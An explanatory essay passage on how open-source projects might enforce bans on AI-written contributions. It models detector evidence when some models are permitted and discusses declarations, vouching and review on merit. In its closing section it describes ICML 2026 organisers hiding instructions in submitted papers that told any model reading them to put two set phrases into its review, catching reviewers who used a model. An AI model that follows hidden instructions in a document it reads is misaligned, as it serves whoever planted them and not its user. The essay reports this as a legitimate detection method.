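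Some of this caution makes sense, since people can usually explain code they wrote themselves. But a contributor who discloses AI use and has tested the patch carefully may face more questions than someone who hides it and has tested nothing. Projects could reduce this unfairness by asking every contributor for the same evidence of testing, whether or not they mention AI.

### What an exception does to the evidence

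A project might ban AI in general but allow ethically sourced models. This seems fairer to contributors who chose their model carefully, but it makes the rule harder to enforce, because a flag rarely shows which model someone used.

Under a full ban, a correct flag is evidence of a breach. In the earlier example with 10,000 submissions, 91% of flags were correct. Now suppose a share $c$ of AI users run permitted models, and the detector flags their work as often as anyone else's. The chance that a flagged submission broke the rule is

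$$0.91(1-c)$$

When $c$ is above about 45%, a flagged contributor is more likely to have followed the rule than to have broken it. A better detector hardly helps, because if half of AI users ran permitted models, half of the flagged contributors would be innocent even if 99.8% of flags correctly identified AI use.

The project can recover much of the lost evidence by allowing these models only if contributors declare them on submission. A flag on undeclared work would once more suggest a breach, whatever model the contributor used. The table compares the two kinds of exception, assuming that everyone who uses a permitted model declares it and nobody makes a false declaration.

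| Share of AI users with a permitted model | Flags that show a breach, with no declaration required | Flags on undeclared work that show a breach, with a declaration required |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 86% | 91% |
| 25% | 68% | 89% |
| 50% | 46% | 84% |
| 75% | 23% | 72% |
| 90% | 9% | 51% |

The last column still falls because there is less undeclared AI work to find, while the detector keeps flagging some human work by mistake.

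In practice $c$ may be small, since permitted models are much weaker than the leading ones. The 5% row suggests that the exception would then do little damage. But these figures describe what contributors did, and a maintainer has only their word for it. Under a full ban, a contributor whose work a detector flags has to deny using any AI. With the exception, they can admit to using AI but say it was Comma, and the maintainer usually can't disprove this. Maintainers who accept every such answer will catch almost nobody, and those who reject every one will punish the people the exception was for.

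Someone required to make a declaration can still falsely name Comma, but they have to put that specific false statement on record before anyone accuses them, which some people will be unwilling to do. If the truth comes out later, the project will also have a clear reason for a penalty.

The exception may also improve honesty, because some contributors who would secretly break a full ban might use a permitted model and say so. If enough of them did this, the project would have fewer breaches, even though it could prove fewer of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would switch.

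### Records, vouching and review on merit

The Software Freedom Conservancy recommends that contributors archive their prompts and other records of each session with the code. These records can support an honest contributor's account, but they are weak evidence against a dishonest contributor, who can edit or invent them. Replaying a saved prompt is only a partial check on whether the records are genuine.

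A project could instead accept work only from people whom an existing member vouches for. Newcomers would have more reason to be honest, because they would first have to earn a member's trust and a lie would embarrass that member. But vouching doesn't show which model a person used, and a trusted member can lie as easily as anyone.

Vouching could also exclude many people. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the changes. A project that turned them away would lose little code at first but might lose more over time, since some long-term maintainers presumably begin with a single small fix. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) adds that the effort of preparing a patch used to be itself a sign of commitment. AI has weakened that sign, so maintainers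 who want to welcome strangers need another way to decide who deserves their time.

Review on merit avoids most of these difficulties because maintainers don't need to know where the work came from. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited change with a clear explanation and evidence of testing, from a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the project accepted it. A maintainer can check most of this during review. Haber's proposal for Debian relies on the same idea.

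This approach suits projects whose main concern is quality. It takes more of reviewers' time when there are many submissions, so a project may also need to limit how many changes a newcomer can have open at once. It doesn't address objections to the training data, the energy use or the loss of human authorship. A project that bans AI for those reasons can't replace its rule with more careful review, and has to decide whether an honour system is better than no rule.

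### A rule that organisers did enforce

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught hundreds of people breaking an AI rule in 2026. It had two policies for the researchers who review submitted papers. One prohibited language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. ICML's *LLM Policy* aims, among other things, to respect authors who don't want their papers fed to a model, so authors could require the strict policy for their own papers if they were willing to follow it when reviewing. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

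*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke the strict rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

The organisers used hidden instructions in each paper rather than ordinary detectors. The instructions told any model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a given pair being chosen for a given paper was less than one in ten billion. Even if every human-written review contained 20 phrases from the list, the expected number of accidental matches in 80,000 reviews would be about 0.001. A person also checked every match,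 in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

Like a watermark match, this evidence was much stronger than a detector's score because it didn't depend on the writer's style. The method can also work on self-hosted models, since the instructions are in the paper and a self-hosted model that reads the file may follow them just as a hosted one does.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method was easy to avoid, especially since people knew about it for most of the review period, and that it mainly caught reviewers who gave a model the whole paper and pasted in its answer. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and the number of reviewers who used AI more carefully is unknown.

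The penalties were also easier to justify than most penalties for AI use. The reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, and those who strongly wanted to use AI had another option. The organisers knew who the reviewers were, and each reviewer had something valuable to lose. Agarwal and colleagues claimed only that the reviewers had broken an agreement, and made no claim about their intentions or the quality of their reviews.

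A software project would find it harder to collect such evidence, because a contributor can describe a bug to a model in their own words, without giving it any file that the project prepared. But a project can copy the agreement. Contributors to Gentoo and many other projects already certify that they have the right to submit their work, and the same form could ask whether they used a model and which one. Like ICML, the project could also offer an alternative to lying, such as a separate queue for declared AI-assisted work. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rejects papers with extensive undisclosed AI use but allows use that authors disclose, so an honest answer doesn't by itself get a paper rejected.
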